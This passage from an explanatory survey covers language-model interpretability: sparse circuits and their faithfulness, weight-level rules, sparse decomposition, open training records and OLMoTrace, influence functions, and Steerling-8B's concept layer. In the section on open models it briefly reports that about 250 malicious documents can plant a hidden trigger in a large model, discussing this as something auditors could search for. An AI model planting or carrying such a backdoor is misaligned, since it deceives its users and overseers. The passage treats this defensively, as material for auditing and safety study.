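The sparse and dense models in this comparison have equal pretraining loss, but sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. This is partly because AI chips are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights do not form such blocks. An Nvidia H100 can do about 989 trillion operations a second on solid blocks but only about 60 trillion on anything else. Better software would help, but Gao and colleagues do not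 expect sparse models ever to match dense ones in efficiency, and they consider it infeasible to train a frontier model this way. They suggest building sparse models up to about the level of GPT-3, finding patterns in them, and looking for those patterns in larger models.

That would require progress on scale, because the researchers could not keep circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The November 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that this is still difficult.

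### Does the circuit describe the original model?

Pruning searches through a vast number of combinations of nodes, so it could assemble a circuit that does the task in a way the full model does not. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, tested this with two-layer models trained on simple stories. The main result mostly held up. Sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense one on two tasks about pronouns, although the advantage was weaker on a third task about question marks. Many of the circuits, however, misdescribed the model:

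- Pruning found a circuit for a nonsense task, in which the model had to continue a sentence with "when" after a girl's name and "is" after a boy's. About 30 nodes achieved over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 nodes for choosing "she" or "he" at a similar loss.
- One attention head looked back at the name in the full model but spread its attention evenly in the pruned one.
- Some nodes changed their meaning. One distinguished questions from statements after pruning but not before.
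- In sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", the pronoun matches the first name. Because the pruning examples always paired a boy with a girl, a circuit could also succeed by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. Many pruning runs found this wrong rule, which fails when both names have the same gender. The full model was right on 81% of such sentences.

Drori set the deleted nodes to zero instead of to their averages because this usually gave smaller circuits, but later thought that averages might have been more faithful. The results show that a circuit can be small, readable and accurate on its task without being faithful, and that rewarding small size encourages this. Because Drori used zeros, the results do not show that OpenAI's published circuits are wrong. One suggestion in the replies to Drori's post was to let an adversary decide which nodes outside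 the circuit to delete and which to leave running. A circuit that works only because particular deletions cancel out would then fail.

OpenAI's two tests cannot rule out this problem. Freezing a circuit shows that its nodes matter, but not that they work as described. The failed bracket counts are stronger evidence, because they occurred in the full model on inputs that pruning had not used. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits do not meet the strictest standard, causal scrubbing. It requires, among other things, that the model still works when irrelevant nodes take any value they had on other inputs, not just their average.

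### Explaining one weight at a time

Another way to avoid the distortions of pruning is to remove a single weight and leave the rest of the model intact. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (July 2026) asked whether a short rule could predict when each weight matters, across all kinds of text and not just one task.

They set a weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model read those passages and proposed up to 100 rules in the form of short Python functions. For one weight, the rule was that the current token is "import" or "from". The researchers then applied two checks:

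recovery = 1 − (L_rule − L_full) / (L_zero − L_full)

inverse = 1 − (L_other − L_full) / (L_zero − L_full)

L is the model's average prediction loss. L_full is the loss of the unchanged model, and L_zero is the loss without the weight. L_rule is the loss when the weight is active only where the rule applies, and L_other is the loss when the weight is active only where the rule does not apply. A good rule has a recovery near 1 and an inverse near 0.

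Suppose removing the weight raises the loss from 2.3400 to 2.3410. If the loss is 2.3401 when the weight is active only where the rule applies, recovery is 0.9. If the loss is 2.3409 when the weight is active only elsewhere, the inverse is 0.1. A weight passes if recovery is at least 0.75 and the inverse is at most 0.25. The rule must also apply to no more than half of all positions, because otherwise a rule that applied everywhere would pass.

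The study covered OpenAI's sparse model, a sparse and a dense model from Drori's project, and Pythia-70m, an ordinary small language model. The last column counts only weights that reliably passed on average across ten more text samples.

| Model | Passed on the original text | Passed on new text | Passed reliably |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
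| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The two Drori models are the fairest comparison because they have the same design and training data. The percentage of weights that passed is about six times as high in the sparse model as in the dense one. These percentages cover only nonzero weights, since a weight of zero needs no explanation. Among the weights with the largest effects, about a quarter passed in the sparse models.

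Even so, most of the nonzero weights in the best model failed. Some may have a clear purpose that the rules cannot express, because nearly all the rules covered only one token and its neighbours, and none could express a condition such as "inside an open string". The pass rates also varied by up to about 30 percentage points depending on which language model wrote the rules, although the order of the four models stayed the same. A rule that passes describes when a weight matters but not what it does. For example, one neuron in the OpenAI model responds to numbers, and its nine incoming weights have separate rules for cases such as one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers. Together these rules are more precise than the label "detects numbers", but they do not explain what the model does with the number.

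### Bridges to an existing dense model

Nearly all models in use are dense, so a readable sparse model is more useful if it also explains a dense one, but it may not do so automatically. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained dense and sparse versions of the same transformer on simple logical proofs. With 75% of the weights at zero, the most important groups of connections overlapped by 0.163 on a scale from 0 to 1, hardly more than the 0.155 expected by chance. The most important attention heads seemed to overlap much more, at 0.67, but this fell to 0.03 when the researchers broke ties between equally scored heads at random.

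Gao and colleagues try to make a sparse model match an already trained dense one by connecting the two with bridges. They train the sparse model with a bridge before each attention and MLP step (an MLP is the part of a layer that contains the neurons). Each bridge has an encoder, which translates the dense model's representation into the sparse model's, and a decoder, which translates it back. Training penalises translation errors. It also penalises any difference between the dense model's predictions and those of hybrids that start in one model and switch to the other partway through.

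If this works, a researcher can find a meaningful unit in the sparse model, change it, and carry the change over to the dense model. The OpenAI researchers tried it on two tasks with a four-layer dense model. In the first, they gave the model a string that opened with a double quotation mark and changed the sparse unit for quote type to "single". When they carried the change over, the dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quotation mark. In the second, they changed a unit that tracks whether a line of code should end in a colon. The dense model's answer moved in the expected direction, but less sharply.

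These results suggest that the sparse and dense units stand for related things. They don't show that the two models follow the same steps, and two hand-picked units in a tiny model are too little evidence that bridges would work for a large one. Gao and colleagues call the results preliminary. For frontier models, they propose training a bridged sparse model only on a narrow but important range of behaviour, such as deception or refusals.

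### Splitting the weights of a finished model

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, a paper from August, avoid training a second model. They take a dense weight matrix W from a finished model and look for two sparse matrices whose product is close to it:

W ≈ A · B

The product creates a new set of units between A and B. Each unit reads a few inputs through its column of A and writes to a few outputs through its row of B. Researchers can switch these units on and off to test circuits for sufficiency and necessity, as before. The software chooses A and B so that the output stays close to the original on a small sample of real text. A version that uses no text stays closer to the original weights but changes the model's behaviour more when the matrices are very sparse.

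The researchers needed only a few thousand tokens of text to get a close match when they replaced one matrix in GPT-2, while rival methods that train a replacement needed about a million. Their circuits also had fewer connections than the rivals' at the same performance. Exact splits of the matrix into dense matrices produced circuits with more connections, so the advantage comes from sparsity and not just from splitting the matrix.

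Replacing all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 was harder, because small errors accumulated from layer to layer. Yan and colleagues had to retrain the remaining nonzero values, which reduced the prediction loss from 3.90 to 3.44. A sparse model they trained from scratch with the same number of nonzero weights had a loss of 3.45.

| | Split GPT-2 | Sparse from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Nonzero weights | 26.8 million | 26.8 million |
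| Training text | 20.6 million tokens | 2.9 billion tokens |
| Prediction loss | 3.44 | 3.45 |

The saving is real for anyone who already has a trained model, but the table leaves out the text GPT-2 was originally trained on. Both models also kept about 32% of the weights, far more than OpenAI's sparsest models, so the comparison does not show that splitting gives equally readable circuits. The evidence on readability is limited. Yan and colleagues examined what six units meant in a circuit for comparing numbers, and four seemed to concern numbers, quantities or measurements.

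They also split a single matrix in the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, with similar savings, but have not tried to replace a whole model of that size. Different settings can produce different units from the same matrix, so the units are only one possible description of the original weights. The circuits also describe the approximation A · B, which may behave differently from W on unusual inputs.

Other methods retrain the finished model, so the explanation may apply only to the new version. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) makes a model's attention sparse after ordinary training. In GPT-2, the new circuits overlapped with the old ones by only about 40–50%. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) shrinks the circuit for one chosen behaviour and undoes any step that does too much harm to that behaviour or to the model's general predictions.

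### What kind of explanation a circuit is

Some circuits are local explanations. Korznikov and colleagues looked for the neurons behind single predictions, such as "eat" after "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to". Eleven neurons were enough to keep 95% of the word's probability. But another sentence that ends in "eat" may need different neurons.

The quotation circuit covers more because the same 12 nodes have to work for every string in the task, whatever the text between the marks. A reader can use them to predict the model's answer on a new string. The paper's first author, posting about the work as leogao (2025), calls the circuits "global rather than datapoint dependent".

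However, the circuits are global explanations only within their task. Unlike the curves of an additive model, they do not add up to the whole model. Circuits share nodes, nobody has a list of all the behaviours a language model has, and 20 circuits for Python punctuation and syntax explain little of its other behaviour. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) acknowledges that large parts of even these small models remain unexplained. The rules for single weights, by contrast, apply to all text, but each covers only one connection.

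Circuits are also more useful for exploring a model than for explaining its outputs in deployment. OpenAI released the sparse models, their pruned circuits and a tool for viewing them, so outsiders can inspect a circuit or test it on new code. But the models do not explain each output as they produce it. Someone who wanted to know why a model had written a particular line would have to work out which behaviour the line was an example of, and then hope a researcher had already found the circuit for that behaviour.

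## Open training records: tracing outputs to data

A circuit can show what a network computes, but not how training led the network to compute it. To investigate that, outsiders need the training data, the training code, and copies of the model from different points in training. Most developers release only the finished weights, or nothing. A few release the whole record, which lets outsiders explain an output by the texts the model learned from instead of by the parts of the model that produced it.

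### LLM360 and the case for complete records

Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2023), in *LLM360*, proposed making language models fully transparent by publishing everything that went into them. They compared 14 earlier models with downloadable weights on seven items, such as the training code, the data, and the checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). Developers tended to disclose less about newer models, and disclosed none of the seven items for Mistral and Yi, both from autumn 2023.

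Under the proposal, developers would publish the training data and its order, the code and settings, every checkpoint, and the logs and test scores. The researchers did this for two models with 6.7 billion parameters each. One of them, Amber, was trained on 1.26 trillion tokens split into 360 chunks, with a checkpoint for each.

Amber had the same architecture as Meta's LLaMA 7B and nearly the same training settings, but averaged 45.2 on four benchmarks, compared with 49.7 for LLaMA. This gap suggests that the training data matter. Liu and colleagues at LLM360 point out that Meta never described LLaMA's exact training data in detail.

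Even this record had gaps. Four chunks caused numerical errors, so the researchers skipped them and reused the first four. A search of Amber's source datasets may therefore find texts that the model never learned from. The researchers also list the optimizer states among the published items, but acknowledge elsewhere that they failed to save Amber's. Training uses these running averages to set the size of each weight's next adjustment, so without them nobody can resume training exactly from a checkpoint.

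### What Ai2 publishes

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit organisation, has released several generations of fully open models called OLMo. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe models with 7 and 32 billion parameters and publish what they call the entire "model flow", from raw data to finished chatbot. On 30 November 2026, Ai2 released its newest language models, five small models for research with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters (Ai2, *Introducing Olmicro*).

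| Training stage | Olmo 3: published data | Olmicro: published data | Olmicro: published checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on general text | Up to 5.9 trillion tokens, plus the 9-trillion-token pool they came from | 423 billion to 5.07 trillion tokens, depending on the model | Every 1,000 steps |
| Mid-training on selected text | 100 billion tokens, plus a pool of 2 trillion | 100 billion tokens | Every 1,000 steps |
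| Training on long documents | 50 or 100 billion tokens, plus a pool of 640 billion | 100 billion tokens | Every 1,000 steps for the largest model, every 5,000 for the others |
| Post-training as an assistant | Example answers, preference data, and problems for reinforcement learning | None, as these are base models | None |

Ai2 also releases Olmo 3's training code, evaluation code, logs and intermediate checkpoints. The data pools let researchers test selections other than Ai2's. Olmicro has 1,707 intermediate checkpoints, and Ai2 includes the results of shorter experiments that compare architectures.

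### How OLMoTrace finds a match

Ai2's tool for tracing outputs, OLMoTrace, appears as a button next to the answers in its online chat. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe five steps:

1. The software finds every passage in the answer that also occurs word for word in the training data. A passage cannot run past the end of a sentence or begin or end inside a word, and the software ignores passages that lie within a longer match.
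2. It keeps the most distinctive passages. To measure this, it multiplies together how common each token is in the training data, so long passages with rare words get the lowest values. It keeps one passage for every 20 tokens in the answer.
3. For each remaining passage, it retrieves up to ten documents that contain it. If there are more, it picks ten at random.
4. It merges overlapping passages, and also merges excerpts from the same document.
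5. It ranks the documents with BM25, a standard search formula that rewards sharing rare words with a query. The query here is the user's question together with the whole answer.

The search in the first step covers 3.2 billion documents with 4.6 trillion tokens. It is fast because Ai2 has already sorted every position in the data alphabetically by the text that follows it, so passages that begin the same way are next to each other. To find the longest match starting at a given word, the software looks up where the answer's text from that word onward would belong in the list and checks the two neighbouring entries. Each lookup takes about 40 steps because every step halves the part of the list left to search.

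The researchers timed the first three steps, which need the most computing, on 98 conversations. Answers averaged 458 tokens, and the search averaged 4.46 seconds.

A human expert rated the relevance of the top five documents for each conversation from 0 (a different topic) to 3 (a direct match). The top document averaged 1.90 and the top five averaged 1.43. GPT-4o mostly agreed with the expert (correlation 0.73), so the researchers used its ratings to improve the settings. In the final version, GPT-4o gave 63% of the top documents a 2 or 3. The rest were on a different or broader topic, or had too little information to tell. The 63% figure may be slightly high, because the researchers had tuned the system to GPT-4o's ratings.

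### Two traces

In one published example, an OLMo model wrote, "The space needle was built for the 1962 World Fair". OLMoTrace highlighted these words because the same sequence occurs in the training data, and listed ten documents that contain it. The user can open a document, read the surrounding text, and in most cases follow a link to the original web page. This helps the user check whether the claim comes from a reliable source. However, the highlight only means that the wording occurs in the data, so a false sentence copied across ten websites would also be highlighted.

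In *Olmo 3 is a fully open LLM*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) reports trying a harder case. Ai2's *Olmo 3* announcement had promised that users could trace the model's reasoning to the data and training decisions that produced it. Willison asked the 32-billion-parameter model for a conference biography of himself, and in its reasoning it wrongly stated that he worked at Anthropic and had co-founded a company. OLMoTrace matched phrases such as "is a software engineer and entrepreneur based in", but none of the documents it highlighted had anything to do with him. The trace therefore explained some of the stock phrases in the biography but not the errors.

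### What matching cannot show

Liu and colleagues at Ai2 warn against treating the retrieved documents as causes of the output, or even as evidence for it. A model can produce a common phrase without relying on any particular document that contains it. In another of their examples, one line of a model's solution to a competition maths problem appeared word for word in the post-training data. The model may have memorised the line or learned to do such calculations from thousands of others.

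Matching can also miss the real source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested whether OLMoTrace could find the source of code whose variables had been renamed. Each new name breaks up the matching text, leaving short fragments that many programs share. OLMoTrace did well on pieces of 7 tokens. On pieces longer than 15 tokens, it scored 30 to 45 percentage points below a rival method on a measure that rewards ranking the true source near the top.

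Users may also find the fewest matches where they most want an explanation. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied the tool to moral judgments by a 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. Of the tokens that matched training text, 86% were in the model's reasoning, 12% in its explanation, and about 1% in its decision. We would expect some of this gap if the decision is much shorter than the reasoning, but a user who asks why the model chose one option still gets almost no help from the matches.

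### Influence functions

A causal explanation would answer a different question: how would the output change if a document had not been in the training data? The direct way to find out is to train the model again without it, but one training run of Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter model would cost about $2.75 million, by Ettinger and colleagues' estimate. Influence functions, which Koh and Liang applied to neural networks in 2017, estimate the answer without retraining:

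influence of z on q = g_q · H⁻¹ g_z

Here g_z is the gradient for a training document z, which lists how the model's error on z would change if each weight increased slightly. g_q is the same kind of list for the output we want to explain, and H describes how the gradients themselves change as the weights move. If we ignore H, then in a model with only two weights, a question with gradient (2, 1) and a document with gradient (1, 1) give an influence of 2 + 1 = 3. The document pushed the weights in a direction that also helps with the question. A document with gradient (−1, 0) has an influence of −2, so it made the model worse at the question. In a 7-billion-parameter model, each gradient has 7 billion numbers and H has about 49 quintillion, and the calculation needs a gradient for every document. Researchers therefore compress the gradients, approximate H and usually study only a sample of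 the data, which can make the estimates less accurate.

Researchers can test methods for tracing outputs to training data on facts that a model learned at a known time. *TRAK* (2023) uses a benchmark in which a model is trained further on a set of abstracts. The method then has to find the abstracts that let the model answer questions it couldn't answer before.

### Which texts support which abilities

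An open corpus also allows global explanations, because researchers can search it, sort it by topic and ask which kinds of text support a general ability. *Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) does this for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3.

The model's pretraining data contain about 1.26 billion different documents. Software sorted 87% of them by 24 topics and 24 formats into 576 categories, such as question-and-answer threads about social life. It left out code, mathematics and reference works, which did not fit the categories. The researchers then sampled up to 10,000 documents per category, 5.68 million in all, and estimated how much each one influenced the model's answers on four benchmarks. They averaged the scores within each category because scores for single documents are too noisy to trust.

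SocialIQA, which tests reasoning about everyday social situations, had a very different profile from the other three benchmarks. Its correlation with each of them was at most 0.22, while their correlations with one another reached 0.86. Data in the literature and social life categories helped with SocialIQA but hurt on the other tests, which benefited most from documentation. The social-science knowledge test was therefore more like the science tests than like SocialIQA. The category with the most influence on SocialIQA was literature in the format of customer support, at 16 standard deviations above the average. This is an odd combination, and it is hard to tell from the name what the documents contain or why they would help.

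To test whether these influences were causal, the researchers trained the model to "unlearn" the most influential documents on a topic and compared the damage with that from unlearning random documents on the same topic.

| Benchmark | Ability | Extra damage from unlearning influential documents |
|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA | Social reasoning | Clear |
| MMLU STEM | Science knowledge | Weak evidence |
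| MMLU Social Sciences | Social-science knowledge | Not significant |
| ARC-Challenge | Science reasoning | None, slightly less damage |

The test therefore clearly supported the influence scores for only one of the four benchmarks. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack*, an article about the study, mentions only the successful test on literature and SocialIQA. It also describes the test as deleting data, but the test used unlearning, which adjusts a finished model and may not have the same effect as never training on the documents.

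MATS, a research programme that helped fund the study, lists a revised version that adds two more open models. Unlearning had selective effects in both, but the map of which texts support which abilities differed between sets of models and data. The map for Olmo 3 is therefore a global explanation only of that model. The project used about 37,000 hours on high-end GPUs, even though its influence scores covered less than 0.5% of the documents.

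Post-training datasets are easier to trace because they are smaller. OLMo 2's post-training data total 1.7 million documents, compared with about 3.1 billion for pretraining. In September 2026, Ai2 reported that Goodfire, an interpretability company, had traced unwanted behaviour to individual post-training examples and tested ways to fix it.

### Following a model through training

Checkpoints also let researchers see when an ability appears. Liu and colleagues at LLM360 tested all 360 checkpoints of Amber. Its scores on ARC and on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, rose throughout training. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell at first and rose later. Its score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, seemed to fall during training.

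They also measured memorisation by sampling 1,000 sequences from each chunk, giving the model the first 32 tokens of each, and checking how many of the next 32 it reproduced. Amber reproduced all 32 for more than 1% of the sequences. Checkpoints had memorised the most recent chunks best. Memorisation of a given chunk fell slightly as training continued, then rose again, although the model had not been trained on that chunk again.

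These results show when Amber's behaviour changed, but not what changed inside the model. Similarly, comparing models of different sizes can help predict their scores without showing how they answer questions. Ai2 reports that a trend line through the benchmark scores of the four smaller Olmicro models predicts the largest model's average of 56.5 to within 0.3 points.

### Open models can still be opaque

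*LLM360 K2* (2025), the report on a later LLM360 model with 65 billion parameters, describes open release as a way of "unlocking the black box". Open release does show how a model was developed, but the representations inside K2 and Olmo 3 are still as unlabelled as those in a closed model.

*Technologies for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Toreini, Aitken and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes explainability, which helps people understand a system's outputs, from auditability, which lets outsiders supervise and challenge the system. Open records mainly provide auditability. For example, Willison mentions a finding by Anthropic that 250 malicious documents can be enough to plant a hidden trigger in a large model. Outsiders can search for such documents only if the training data are published. Even then, an auditor needs some idea of what to look for, because 250 documents among 1.26 billion is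 about one in five million.

Some developers try to connect training data to the model's calculation. Steerling-8B can retrieve training text similar to what it generates, as Madsen and colleagues describe. PRISM, by Ley and colleagues, builds its final representation mostly from a few learned prototypes, which can be traced to training data. If a prototype raises the logit of "loan", for example, a reader can look at training passages in which the same prototype was active, even if they share no wording with the output. The advantage over phrase matching is that the prototype is part of the calculation and its direct effect on the logit is known. But this doesn't prove that any particular passage caused the output. If the developers removed one and retrained the model, many similar passages might produce almost the same prototype.

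## Steerling-8B: how the model was built

Steerling-8B is a language model with 8 billion parameters that combines several of the ideas above. Like CB-LLM, it makes its predictions through a layer of concepts, but it has tens of thousands of named concepts rather than at most a few hundred, and its training text had concept labels from the start. Guide Labs trained it from scratch because, according to Madsen and colleagues, constraints work best while the representations are still forming. They think the same method can be used to fine-tune an already trained model, but with weaker guarantees.

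### Five conditions

Madsen and colleagues want users to be able to find out, for any output, which parts of the input mattered, which ideas inside the model contributed, and which training texts resemble it. They set five conditions a model must meet for people to rely on its explanations, and each requires a change to ordinary training.

| Condition | In plain words | Change to training |
|---|---|---|
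| Nativeness | The parts named in the explanation are parts the model computes with | Send the prediction through a layer of concepts |
| Agreement | The explanation correctly predicts what happens when someone edits those parts | Make the output a sum of the concepts' contributions |
| Validity | The edits resemble situations the model met in training | Train on text with missing words |
| Interpretation | The description of each part matches what the part stands for | Label the training text with concepts, and penalise the model for departing from the labels |
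| Coverage | The explained parts account for enough of the prediction, and the explanation shows how much is left over | Penalise the model for relying on the leftover part |

Agreement has a precise form. Let Δ be the change in a token's logit after an edit, and let Δ̂ be the change that the explanation predicts without running the edited model. Agreement requires

|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ ξ

where ξ is a chosen tolerance. If an explanation gives a concept credit for 2.4 points of a logit, but removing the concept lowers the logit by only 2.1, the model fails for any tolerance below 0.3. Coverage has a threshold too, the minimum share of the prediction that the explained parts must supply. A model can therefore meet the definition with one pair of thresholds and fail it with a stricter pair.

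The first three conditions can hold while the fourth fails. For example, a concept called "sports" might also carry information about gender, which is the leakage problem of earlier concept bottlenecks. The explanation would still correctly predict the effect of editing "sports", but the concept's name would mislead the reader.

Madsen and colleagues do not claim that people can understand the whole model. When they announced their technical report in June 2026, they called Steerling-8B "not a fully transparent model".

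### Atlas: labelling the training text

To teach a model concepts, developers need text with concept labels, and no existing list of concepts suited a general language model. Lists of common words lack broader ideas, and CB-LLM's four news topics cover only news. Monson, Azim and Adebayo (2025), in *Atlas*, announced an automated system that created a list from the text itself and then labelled 1.5 trillion tokens with it. It works in six steps:

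1. The software samples 6.6 million documents, including web pages, academic writing, mathematics, code, and questions with answers.
2. It joins neighbouring sentences into chunks of about 150 tokens, or about 256 for mathematics and code. This gives 44 million chunks.
3. A language model, Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, writes 10 to 15 short tags for each chunk. The result is about 500 million tags, of which 14 million are different.
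4. The software turns each different tag into a vector and sorts the vectors into 80,000 clusters, so that "missing pet" and "missing dog" end up together. Mistral scores how well the tags in each cluster fit together, and the software discards about 17,000 clusters with low scores.
5. Mistral gives each remaining cluster a name and a one-sentence description. The software then merges near-duplicates in several rounds, which leaves over 33,000 concepts.
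6. A much smaller model, the annotator, learns from 2.3 million of the chunks to predict which concepts a chunk contains. It then labels the full corpus of about 11 billion chunks.

Guide Labs chose Mistral mainly for reliability. Other models it tried got stuck in repetitive loops or returned the wrong number of fields, and even a 1% failure rate would have spoiled about 440,000 chunks.

One web document about Pokémon shows what the third step produces. In one of its chunks, the text explains that a player's chance of finding a rare "Shiny" Pokémon rises with the length of the current streak, because the game makes up to 41 attempts to generate one. Mistral's tags for this chunk included the following:

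| What the tags describe | Examples |
|---|---|
| Main topic | "video-games", "shiny-mechanics" |
| Purpose of the text | "how-to", "explanatory" |
| Tone | "technical", "neutral" |
| Minor topics | "random-generation", "streaks" |

Another chunk of the same document retells a fishing scene from the television series, and its tags include "anime", "storytelling" and "fishing-techniques". If the whole document shared one set of labels, the passage about probabilities would also be labeled with fishing. Later steps replace these raw tags with concepts from the common list.

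The finished list has 33,732 labels. About 33,600 are topics from the clustering, and the rest come from short fixed lists of tones, references to demographic groups, and categories relevant to AI alignment. Science accounts for 38% of the list and medicine for 8%, which reflects the sampled text. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that the concepts mostly describe what a passage is about. The list is less suited to describing how a model reasons, for example whether it is carrying a digit in a sum.

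The labels became less accurate at each stage. The Mistral model that had written the tags and named the clusters also rated how relevant the labels were to their chunks, on a scale from 1 to 5, where 2 means a weak or tangential connection. The original tags averaged 3.62, the concepts that replaced them 3.50, and the annotator's predictions on new chunks 2.94. Steerling-8B learned from the annotator's predictions, so many of its labels name something only moderately present in the text. The Mistral model's ratings could have been biased toward its own work, but people who rated small samples of the tags and concepts gave scores about 0.4 higher, which is some reassurance. Guide Labs tested separately whether the names make sense to people.

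### Learning from missing words

Steerling-8B uses masked diffusion, whereas most language models learn to predict the next token from the ones before it. Training replaces a random share of the tokens with a mask token, and the model learns to restore the originals. The loss is the usual −log p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct token, averaged over the masked positions.

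To generate text, the model starts with a block of 64 masks. It predicts every position, keeps its most confident prediction, and runs again with that token in place until no masks remain. After "The bank approved her", it might choose "application" before filling in "loan" to its left.

In a standard diffusion model, every token attends to every other token, so each new token changes the calculation everywhere and the software cannot reuse earlier results. Guide Labs' *Causal Diffusion Language Models* introduced a variant with block-causal attention, in which a token attends to everything in its own block and earlier blocks, but nothing in later ones. The results for a finished block stay fixed, so the software can store and reuse them. Block Diffusion, an older design, has the same attention pattern but trains on a clean copy of each text alongside the masked one. The Guide Labs variant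 leaves out the clean copy, which roughly halves the computation needed for training.

The mask also makes it safer to explain an output by deleting words, because a blank is no longer an unfamiliar input. Steerling-8B has seen masks throughout training and has learned to make predictions without the hidden words. The effect of input token i on the logit of an output token y is

α_i = ℓ_y(x) − ℓ_y(x with token i masked)

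If "mud" has a logit of 3.7 after "river bank" and 1.2 once a mask replaces "river", then "river" contributed 2.5. Both numbers come from kinds of input that the model was trained on. However, a model trained to fill gaps can often predict a hidden word from its neighbours. A word that repeats information from elsewhere in the prompt may therefore score close to zero, even if the model uses it.

Madsen and colleagues also preferred diffusion because concepts usually span several words, and a diffusion model predicts a group of positions together. They trained smaller next-token models with the concept layer too, which does not depend on diffusion.

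### The concept module

Between the final representation h and the output layer, Steerling-8B has a concept module, which rewrites h as a sum of three parts:

h = k̂ + û + ε

The first part, k̂, comes from the known concepts on the Atlas list. A small network takes h as input and gives each known concept a score between 0 and 1. Each concept has a learned vector, and k̂ is the sum of these vectors, each multiplied by its score. The second part, û, is computed the same way from 101,196 unknown concepts, which have no labels in training. The residual ε is what remains of h after subtracting k̂ and û.

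Because the output layer is linear, each logit h · W_y splits into the same three parts:

ℓ_y = k̂ · W_y + û · W_y + ε · W_y

The example from the beginning had h = (2, −1, 0.5), with output weights of (1, 0, 2) for "loan" and (0.5, 1, 0) for "river". Suppose the model has just one known concept, "banking", with the vector (2, 0, 0.5), and one unknown concept with the vector (0.5, −1, 0), and both have a score of 0.8.

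| Part | Vector | Effect on "loan" | Effect on "river" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known: "banking" | (1.6, 0, 0.4) | +2.4 | +0.8 |
| Unknown concept | (0.4, −0.8, 0) | +0.4 | −0.6 |
| Residual | (0, −0.2, 0.1) | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| **Total** | **(2, −1, 0.5)** | **3.0** | **0** |

If we set the "banking" part of h to zero and leave the other parts unchanged, the logits become 0.6 and −0.8, and the probability of "loan" falls from 95% to 80%. The table predicts this exactly, so agreement holds with a tolerance of zero for edits made at this point in the model.

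The three parts add up to h exactly because the residual is whatever remains after subtracting the other two. They would do so even if "banking" had a random vector and a random score. The software has to hold the residual fixed during an edit, because recalculating it would cancel the change. Writing h as a sum makes the concepts' contributions easy to calculate, but only training can make them meaningful or large.

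An early version of the module, described in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025), had no residual. It passed only the known and unknown concepts to the output layer, so everything in a prediction came from some concept. In a later test with a model of about 1.5 billion parameters, removing the residual lowered accuracy on HellaSwag from about 36% to 31%; random guessing gives 25%. Madsen and colleagues therefore kept the residual. To discourage the model from relying on it, they dropped it at random during training, at a rate of 10% at first and 30% later.

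The unknown concepts serve a similar purpose to CB-LLM's unlabelled layer, but people can examine them one at a time. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) reports that some stand for British spelling, the word "you" in six languages, and broken Unicode text. Until someone identifies an unknown concept, an explanation can give its contribution to a logit but not its meaning.

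None of this explains how the model arrives at its scores. Thirty-two ordinary transformer layers produce h, and they are as opaque as the network that sets the weights in a Backpack. The table shows how a "banking" score of 0.8 affects "loan", but not why the score is 0.8. Ismail and colleagues describe a way to estimate which words in the prompt raised a concept's score, but it would not show the steps from those words to the score.

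### Four losses

Training minimises the sum of four equally weighted losses. The first is the ordinary penalty for failing to restore masked tokens, calculated after the concept module has rewritten h.

The second is the concept loss, which ties each known concept to its label. The difficulty is that Atlas labels whole chunks, while the model scores every token. A label of "banking" means that the concept occurs somewhere in the chunk but not where. The software therefore combines the token scores into the probability that at least one of the masked tokens expresses the concept:

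P = 1 − (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂)…(1 − k_n)

Suppose three masked tokens have "banking" scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. The probability that none of them expresses the concept is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.216, so P, the probability that at least one does, is 0.784. If the chunk has the label, the loss is −log 0.784, or 0.24. Raising the third score to 0.9 would lower the loss to 0.07, while raising the first from 0.1 to 0.3 would lower it only to 0.18. Training therefore most strongly favors raising the score that is already highest, so the model can learn where a concept occurs without labels for single tokens.

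In long chunks, the formula can give a high P even when no single token clearly expresses the concept. If 100 masked tokens each have a score of only 0.02, P is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87%. The concept loss also counts every missing label as a "no", although Atlas does not check that unlabeled concepts are absent from a chunk. When the annotator misses a concept, the model therefore learns to miss it too.

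The third loss, for reconstruction, trains the unknown concepts to supply what the known ones leave out. The target is h minus the known part calculated from the correct labels. In the example, a correct label would give "banking" a score of 1, which would make the known part (2, 0, 0.5) and the target (0, −1, 0). The model's unknown part was (0.4, −0.8, 0), so the squared error is 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.20. As this error shrinks, less is left for the residual.

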